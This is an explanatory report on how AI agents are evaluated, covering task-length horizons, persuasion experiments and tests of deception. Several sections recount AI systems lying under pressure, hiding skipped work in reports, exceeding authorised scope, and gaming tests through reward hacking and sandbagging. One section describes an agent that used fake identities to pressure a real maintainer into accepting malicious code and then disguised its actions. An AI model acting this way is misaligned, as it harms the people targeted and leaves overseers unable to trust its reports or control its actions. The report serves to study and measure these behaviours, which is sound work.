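Andon Labs hopes its tests will help to show whether training on code prepares a model for this kind of work, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser. The Arena results show that models can use strategies against each other. Measuring a time horizon for such strategies would also require timing human players on the same problem against comparable opponents.

### Steps, hours and human time

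The original Vending-Bench shows that a task's length can be measured in several ways, none of them definitive. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, typically used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours on a computer. The model that lasted longest, o3-mini, reached 222 simulated days, while the human participant covered 67 in five hours. Only the person's five hours resemble what METR means by human time.

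Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires. They distinguish this from a model's context window, which is how much text it can consider at once, and from whether a system remembers earlier sessions. An agent with a short context window can still complete a task of many steps if its software summarises earlier work well. Better software can therefore lengthen the horizon measured for the same model.

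The number of steps an agent takes can also be a poor guide to the number a task requires. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that an agent that fails repeatedly can take 80 operations to do a task that needs 20. They describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run would look substantial if measured by its 98 actions or 22 minutes, but the agent's only effects outside itself were the new account name and a message to the wrong person.

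Their study of 95 failed runs also gives some idea of where long tasks go wrong. The error that led to failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to prevent the failure in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

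These results suggest that many failures come from a bad decision that the agent never reconsiders, rather than from a late slip in carrying out a good plan. The evidence is seriously limited because an AI model, Claude, did the annotation, and because nearly all the runs came from one public collection of failures, so the runs are not representative of what current agents do. The results still give a reason to doubt that steady improvements in step accuracy would be enough to make agents succeed at any long task.

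### Planning without written reasoning

Most leading models reason in writing before they act, which helps them plan and lets evaluators read their reasoning. A model that could plan well without writing would be harder to supervise. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, measured one part of this ability in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). He gave models fairly easy mathematics problems, had them answer immediately without written working, and applied METR's method to the results.

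Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and this had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are a weak point because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 itself estimate how long a typical AIME competitor would need. On METR's suite, where models can reason in writing and use tools, the same model had a horizon of about five hours. That is more than 80 times as long, but the two sets of tasks are too different for the ratio to measure how much written reasoning helps.

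Sinha and colleagues found a much lower limit on their task. Without written reasoning, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably look up and add more than six numbers in one turn, a task that a person could probably do in about a minute. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, managed more than 100. These were different models from Greenblatt's, but the results suggest that a model's time horizon without written reasoning depends heavily on the kind of problem, as ordinary time horizons do.

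Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure based on a model's design rather than its test results. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through something people can read, such as written reasoning. It is a proxy for how much unwritten step-by-step thinking a design allows. It isn't tied to how long tasks take people, and a model may not make good use of the depth it has.

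A 3.5-minute horizon on mathematics problems means a model can work out a short calculation internally. It doesn't show that the model can plan several hours of action, which also requires predicting what will happen and remembering what to do next. It doesn't rule this out either, because an agent acts many times during a task and could plan a little at each step. It could also use the files it edits and the messages it sends to keep track of its progress, without writing the plan down.

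## How persuasion is measured, and whether task length can capture it

None of the tasks in METR's suite requires an AI model to change anyone's mind. To measure that ability, researchers randomly assign people to a conversation with an AI model, a conversation with a human persuader, or a control conversation about something unrelated. They compare the groups' average opinions or behaviour. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is good evidence that the conversations caused it.

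Participants usually rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. If the average rating afterwards is 62 in the AI group and 50 in the control group, the AI's effect is 12 points. Other experiments measure behaviour, such as whether people sign a petition or how much of a bonus they give to charity.

A program can check a converted file and mark the run as a pass or a fail, but a single conversation can't be marked this way because nobody knows what the participant would have thought without it. The effect can be large or small, and researchers can measure it only as a difference between group averages. They also instruct the models to persuade, so these experiments measure ability rather than propensity.

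### AI against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with people who had good reason to be persuasive. Its four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 online participants, who were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the list of issues a week in advance. Top performers could win bonuses of £1,000. In the first three experiments, each conversation was about one of ten UK policy positions and typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

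In the first two experiments, AI models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group. The debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI models moved them 5.9 points more. No individual human persuader did better than the AI.

Some debaters then got a coaching tool, with which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater:

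| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a message | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 second | 0 |

When limited to human speed, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 when unrestricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that much of the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information in the same conversation. A time horizon would miss this advantage because it doesn't count how fast an AI works.

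The fourth experiment measured donations. Each of 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or a control AI. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

### What makes a model persuasive

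A larger experiment tested which features of an AI model matter for persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They compared models of different sizes and varied the instructions and the post-training, which is the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text.

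| Change | Gain in effect | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much training computation | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| 100 times as much training computation | 3.2 points | 10.6 points |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, same size | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
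| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

The two gains from scale are predictions from a fitted line. To select replies, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 candidates, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted change.

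Several of the changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The newer version's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

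The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its share of inaccurate claims rose, but it did not become more persuasive. But the 2026 experiments suggest that audiences are poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

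These results cast doubt on using a general capability score to predict how persuasive a model is. The newer GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although developers probably trained both of those with far more computation. Selecting replies also made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A low score on general tests is therefore weak evidence that a model adapted for persuasion will be unpersuasive.

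Training computation is only a rough measure of general capability, and the study did not compare persuasiveness with time horizons. General ability probably helps models persuade, because among open models with identical post-training, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Among models with commercial developers' own post-training, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points, and the true effect could easily be zero.

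Persuasiveness also seems to have grown much more slowly than time horizons. The best models' horizons rose from about one hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours a year later. The average persuasive effect was 13.9 points in the first two experiments with human experts, only a little above the 11.8 points for GPT-4o in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the issues and instructions differed, and the later average includes weaker models. But an effect measured on a 100-point scale also can't keep doubling.

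### Trying to build a persuasion horizon

Capability anchoring could in principle express persuasive ability in hours too, if researchers had a set of persuasion tasks, such as getting an opponent of a policy to support it.

The first obstacle is that the time a human spends persuading someone may not reflect how difficult the task is. A programming task may take eight hours because it involves a lot of work, but a conversation lasts only as long as the listener will stay and the rules allow. In the experiments with human experts, participants could leave after the second turn, and every conversation ended by the tenth. A long conversation might mean that the listener was stubborn or was just enjoying it. It is also unclear whether someone still unconvinced after 15 minutes would change their mind after an hour. Without a known relationship between conversation time and persuasion, difficulty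 can't be converted into task length.

Difficulty also depends on the audience. METR can reset a task and give every model the same problem, but researchers cannot reset a person's opinion. They have to use new participants or new issues, and the choice affects the result. In the 2025 study, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed, whose opinions also had more room to change. The same model could therefore have a longer horizon if it were tested on a different sample of people.

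Finally, there is no agreed pass mark. In the canvasser experiment, the AI models' effect was about 12.8 points and the canvassers' was 6.9. Both groups would pass at a threshold of 5 points, only the AI at 10, and neither at 15. Judging individual participants instead would not help much, because if a pass meant ending up above the middle of the scale, some people in the control group would pass too.

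A signature on a petition looks like a more natural pass mark, but the methods that work best for getting signatures differ from those that work best for changing opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of strategies.

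In the first experiment, the correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing increased mostly among those who did. A single persuasion horizon would have to combine the ability to change opinions with the ability to get people to sign, or leave one out.

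### Hours of canvassing as a unit

A better unit would be the number of hours of human canvassing that produce the same effect as the AI. Researchers would choose one outcome and one audience, assign people at random to AI models or canvassers, and divide the AI's total effect by the effect of an hour of canvassing. They wouldn't need a pass mark or a measure of each conversation's difficulty.

In an invented example, a charity's canvassers hold four conversations an hour, and each conversation increases donations by 5 pence, so an hour of canvassing raises an extra 20 pence. An AI model holds 1,000 conversations that each increase donations by 15 pence, which raises an extra £150. Canvassers would need 750 hours to raise the same amount.

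In the Save the Children experiment, Claude's effect per conversation was about 3.2 times the canvassers', and conversations typically lasted ten minutes. One conversation with Claude therefore had roughly the same effect as 32 minutes of canvassing. But the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and that uncertainty alone means the figure could be anywhere from about 18 minutes to more than two hours.

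The value also depends on the outcome measured. In the experiment on political opinions, the AI models' effect was about 1.9 times that of canvassers from the same firm, so a typical 14-minute AI conversation was worth about 26 minutes of canvassing. Canvassing time can't serve as a unit if the canvassers have no measurable effect, because no number of hours would then match the AI.

Even where it works, this unit measures output rather than a time horizon. The canvassers would spend those 32 minutes on about three people, and METR does not count several short tasks as one long task. An AI's million easy conversations would equal a huge number of canvassing hours, even if the AI could not persuade anyone whose mind is hard to change. Canvassing hours may still be more useful than a time horizon to a campaign or a regulator, since influence over a population depends on both the effect per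 conversation and the number of conversations.

### Limits of the experiments

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, who may be more willing than other people to read long messages from a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage held in 45 of 49 subgroups, but all the participants had chosen to take part. The study also covered only text. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, and friends or doctors may persuade people who already trust them better than a stranger could. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, but this also prevented the human persuaders from using prepared answers.

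The stakes were low, since participants risked at most a £1 bonus. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier research mainly covered public policy and participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Most experiments also involve a single session. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a study of AI shopping assistants, points out that repeated contact could make people either more trusting or more sceptical.

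Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In September 2026, researchers recontacted the participants from the experiments with human experts, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

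The remaining effect of 1.9 points is small, but it makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, which is evidence against the idea that people absorb its long messages without thinking and soon forget them.

### Influence outside a survey

Some researchers doubt these effects will matter much in politics. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues argue that fears about AI and public opinion are likely to prove exaggerated. They expect that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale.

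In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin, a co-author of all three Hackenburg studies, argues that mass influence depends on how many people a message reaches as well as how persuasive it is to each person. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation that shifted their opinion by 13 points, average opinion would move by only 0.13 points. With the decay seen after several months, the change would be about 0.02 points.

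The best reply is that influence does not always require changing the minds of a whole population. The petition experiments suggest that AI can get people who already agree with a cause to act on it, and a campaign may need only a few thousand signatures or donations. Organisations that already pay people to persuade by text could also replace them with AI without finding a new audience. There is also little evidence that people will dismiss arguments because they come from AI, since studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

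The sceptics have the stronger case on broad, lasting changes in opinion, because nobody has shown that large numbers of people would choose to have such conversations without being paid. Their case is weaker for fundraising and mobilisation, where a small, short-lived effect can be enough. Neither argument casts much doubt on the finding that current models can be more persuasive than skilled human strangers in a typed conversation.

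## Deception and covert action in tests scored by success

In the persuasion experiments, researchers instruct a model to change people's minds and measure how well it does. Deception researchers mostly study whether a model misleads people without being told to. They are particularly interested in covert action, in which a model acts against its instructions or its users' wishes and hides or misreports what it did. For example, an agent might skip half the files in a review and then report that the review is complete.

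Two models that pass and fail the same tasks get the same time horizon, even if one of them regularly lies about its work.

### What a pass leaves out

A scoring program checks the result of a task. If the task is to speed up some code, the program measures the speed and checks that the output is still correct. It does not check whether the agent also read private files or whether its closing message describes the work truthfully. Someone has to read the record of the run to find that out. METR's staff do this when a run looks like reward hacking, and AISI reviews transcripts from its published capability evaluations by hand to make sure that cheating has not inflated the results. Both do this to protect the accuracy of the score. If an agent passes honestly but misbehaves in some other way, the score is still correct, and a reviewer looking for cheating may not notice the misbehavior.

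Lying would also rarely help an agent pass METR's tasks, because it has no manager and doesn't need a reviewer's approval. Good behaviour on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave in a job where a person can block its progress.

Even with people added to the tasks, counting only successes would still measure only ability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. Evaluators estimate ability by giving the model good tools, a clear goal and several attempts. To measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, they have to let the model choose and count its choices. A model may be able to write a flawless false report but never do so, and another may lie often but badly.

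### Rare acts in small samples

Even a careful search for covert action can miss behaviour that is rare. Suppose evaluators fully inspect 1,000 independent runs and find no case. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The clean result is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 3,000 cases in a million runs. For any large number of clean runs *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

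| Clean runs | Highest rate still allowed | Cases in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | about 300 |
| 3 million | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, and a widely used model would still show it many times a day.

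With six runs at each of 228 tasks, METR has 1,368 runs per model. If the runs were independent and METR fully inspected all of them, finding no misconduct would put the upper limit on its rate at about 0.2%. But runs at the same task tend to turn out alike. If misconduct depended entirely on the task, six runs would provide no more information than one, and the limit would rise to about 1.3%. If reviewers noticed only half of all cases, the limit would double. It also applies only to situations like the ones tested, so closed programming tasks, however many there are, can't put a limit on how often a model would deceive a code reviewer.

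Developers can search far more runs than METR can. After Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as severe.

That is fewer than one incident per two million flagged transcripts, but the figure is a poor estimate of the danger. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access when it was actually online. The rate among runs with that fault could be far higher. Most of the other transcripts may have involved no comparable opportunity, and if so, they are weak evidence of what Claude would do with one.

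### Covert action before and after training

Propensity tests partly avoid the problem of rare events by giving the model many opportunities to misbehave. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) is one of the largest such studies. It was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The study used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, in which a model could, for example, secretly break a rule or deliberately do badly on a test.

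They then trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of written principles, including a rule against covert action, before acting. The evaluations differed from the training material, so to do well, the models had to apply the principles to new situations.

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Training therefore reduced the rate of covert action about thirtyfold. A model's time horizon could stay the same through such a change, because the model can become more honest about its work without losing any programming skill. The more capable model, o3, had the higher rate before training, but two models are too few to establish a link between capability and covert action.

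The remaining 0.4% would mean 4,000 cases in a million situations like those in the tests. Ordinary work probably involves fewer such situations, so this rate does not predict how often users would encounter the behaviour. Part of the fall may be due to models detecting that they were being tested.

Later studies have looked for the same behaviour in more ordinary jobs. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Smyth and colleagues in which agents had to review a set of files. The agents skipped some of the files in most runs, and in most of those runs they falsely claimed a complete review or concealed the gap. A pass-or-fail test would give the same score to an agent that admitted skipping files and one that lied about it, even though the admission could leave an employer with a short delay instead of a serious mistake.

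### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty separately from knowledge by comparing a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers without that pressure. Otherwise, a more knowledgeable model might seem more honest just because it gives more correct answers.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020. One prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement about the fact, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times. For yes-or-no questions, they add two indirect ones. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. The model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief is wrong. A model that states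 a wrong figure it believes is therefore inaccurate but honest.

Another AI model sorts the answers. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the final result agreed with the automatic one 86.4% of the time. The lying rates varied widely between the models of the time:

| Model | Share of examples on which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
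| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. This is compatible with Claude lying in 26.6% of cases, because models also sometimes evaded the question or had no consistent belief, which the benchmark doesn't count as lying.

Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so larger models tended to know more and lie more. Part of the correlation with honesty may come from the scoring, since a model cannot lie about a fact on which it has no consistent belief, and smaller models probably have fewer consistent beliefs. Ren and colleagues think that differences in honesty probably reflect design decisions and later training more than the ability a model gains from its initial training. In the table, GPT-4.5 lied almost exactly as often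 as GPT-4o, which fits that view.

Casey and colleagues cite two methods from 2026 for making models more honest, both of which raised scores on MASK. One adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs, and the other trains it further on honest answers. These results are evidence that honesty can improve without a more capable model. But MASK covers only explicit falsehoods, so it would miss an agent that finishes a job and leaves an awkward fact out of its report.

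### Deception in social games

Games let researchers observe deception over many turns and against opponents who may detect it. In the game *Among Us*, a few players are secretly impostors who eliminate the others one by one. The other players complete tasks and hold meetings to identify the impostors.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 AI models play a text version of the game and rated them on deceiving and on detecting deception. The ratings were based on Elo, the system used in chess, in which a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 64%. Elo ratings have no ceiling, so unlike percentage scores, they can keep rising as models improve. But they depend on the opponents and have no unit comparable to hours of human work. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception, so progress in general capability may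 not help both skills equally.

The rating measures ability, because the rules assign the impostor its role and an impostor that refuses to mislead anyone will usually lose. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games and found that impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers rather than outright lies. They did this more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win. *Lies We Can See* (2026) extends the game by letting agents see a three-dimensional world and mislead others through where they go and what they do, as well as what they write in meetings.

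Casey and colleagues designed Four Bridges to measure propensity instead, so they gave no player a deceptive role. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. An agent alone in a food room gets two points, two agents sharing one get a point each, and three or more get nothing. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. It can get the maximum score by warning the others and arranging to have a food room to itself, so it doesn't need to deceive anyone to win.

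Eight leading models each played the informed agent 49 times. Overall, they behaved deceptively in 73% of runs:

| Informed agent | Deceptive runs | Most common form, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | Proposed the dangerous room to another agent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Proposed the dangerous room to another agent |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | Stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent another agent there |
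| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | |

Capability did not predict how often a model was deceptive. Claude Sonnet 5, the least capable of the three Claude models, was deceptive least often. But GPT-5.6 Terra is the middle model of its family, and another member of that family was deceptive in 90% of runs.

The definition of deception is broad and includes withholding a warning. The rates also depended heavily on the rules of the test. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when every agent knew that one of them had the information, but telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. A small change to the rules can therefore alter the rates more than a change of model can.

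On a smaller open model, adjusting internal activity reduced deception to 0%, while honesty training reduced it to 6%. But each version was run only 49 times, and zero cases in 49 runs is consistent with a true rate of about 6%, so the study cannot establish which method works better.

### AISI's July incident

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, it gave them internet access and disabled the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

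In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used these to pressure one of the maintainers to approve the change. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

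| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures work out to about 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and about 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had clean records, but 44 clean runs are still consistent with a rate of up to about 7%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left messages and account details that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected effort.

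The score would have shown only whether each agent retrieved the data. AISI discovered the problem because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and it stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. AISI writes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the attempts from succeeding.

AISI's setup contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible to the agent within the permitted scope. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI, it did not explicitly state how they could use the internet. Neither fault fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

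### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI followed this in September by testing whether OpenAI's models would attack software outside the scope of a security exercise. The tools and targets were simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, though in a smaller set of tests.

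Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive simulated developers. It often acknowledged the task's limits in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. When AISI stated that anything not listed was out of scope, the behaviour fell substantially but did not disappear.

Astra was also more open than the older models in that it often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Whether such an attack counts as covert is debatable, since Astra had announced what it wanted to do. But it had no real authorisation, and it still deceived the simulated developers.

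OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond an authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

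Both sets of results can be right. Astra may behave better in most situations but worse in the kind AISI tested, which AISI based partly on earlier incidents. AISI's figures also count completed attacks, so they reflect ability as well as willingness, since a weaker model may start an attack and fail. OpenAI warned in the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A developer that relied on only one of the tests would have reached the wrong conclusion about which model was safer in the other.

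### A shelved model and its successor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used external tools and services without asking permission.

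Neither account gives a rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the model was. But OpenAI's reasons concerned how the model tended to behave. It had designed the model for more complex work with less human help, and a longer time horizon would have been a selling point. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions and to reward correct behaviour in further training. This suggests that it considered the problem a matter of training rather than inherent in the model's capability.

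The November system card for its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He interprets the similar scores as a loss of ground because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible, but the scores alone do not show it.

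The omissions are more informative because the new model was better at the work itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks. A user who saw only that score would expect a more dependable assistant, but would have more reason to check whether its reports leave out problems.

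### Objections to the tests

Many of these tests are arguably contrived. Four Bridges is a game, and players in games often keep secrets. Some MASK prompts ask a model to write material that someone else could use to deceive an audience, so a model that "lies" may be complying with a bad request rather than trying to mislead the user. AISI switched off safeguards that ordinary users cannot remove. None of these studies can therefore show how often models deceive in everyday use.

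These results can still show that a behaviour is possible and which conditions make it more common. There is more reason to take them seriously when the test resembles real work, as with the skipped files and OpenAI's findings on misreporting. AISI's incident also involved a real maintainer, though it began in an artificial exercise.

Intent is harder to establish than behaviour. Researchers can see that an agent posted under a false name, but they have to infer what it believed about the people reading the post. During the July incident, the Mythos 5 agent reasoned that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was probably real, but according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. AISI's technical report, in a passage that Simon Willison quotes, also says it is uncertain how far the model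 recognised that it was acting against real people.

This uncertainty makes it harder to predict how an agent will behave outside an exercise, since one that would deceive fictional characters might not deceive real people. It matters less when judging whether the behaviour is dangerous, because malicious code does the same damage whatever its author believed. Researchers can measure much of the problem without knowing the agent's intent. Casey and colleagues classify behaviour from messages and moves alone, and an evaluator can compare an agent's report with the record of its actions.

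The objection most favourable to time horizons is that complex covert work requires the same skills as other long tasks. An agent slipping malicious code into a project has to research it, write working code, keep a false story consistent and recover when someone objects. AISI's tests of ability fit this argument. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra also completed far more of the unsanctioned simulated attacks than Sol, and greater skill could account for part of that difference.

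A short time horizon is therefore some evidence that a model could not carry out a long covert operation alone. Even so, the skills tested differ from those a covert operation needs, because the simulated network had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders. Peter Haigh, deputy CTO of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that the result did not show that a model could evade a capable team. Simple deception needs none of this skill, since any model that can write a report can leave a known problem out of it.

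## When a model exploits or recognises the test

An agent can misdescribe its work in a closing report without changing its score. Other strategic behaviour changes the score, and therefore the time horizon. Reward hacking raises the horizon because runs count as passes even though the agent did not do the work. Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, lowers it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes sandbagging possible and can also lead the model to behave differently in tests than in real use.

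### How METR finds and rescores cheating

In 2025 METR catalogued reward hacking in its own evaluations by having simple automated monitors read the models' written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, because the models knew that the user did not want them to cheat and cheated anyway. METR also found that monitors were more reliable for complicated reasoning, so shortcuts that take little thought are harder to catch. When a model could use a clue to the answer only by reasoning about it in writing, the reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used the clue.

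For its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to screen 385 runs. The monitor flagged 27. METR's staff read the flagged runs, judged 14 to be real reward hacks (about 4% of all runs screened) and marked those 14 as failures. This lowered the model's 50% time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval from ten hours to six.

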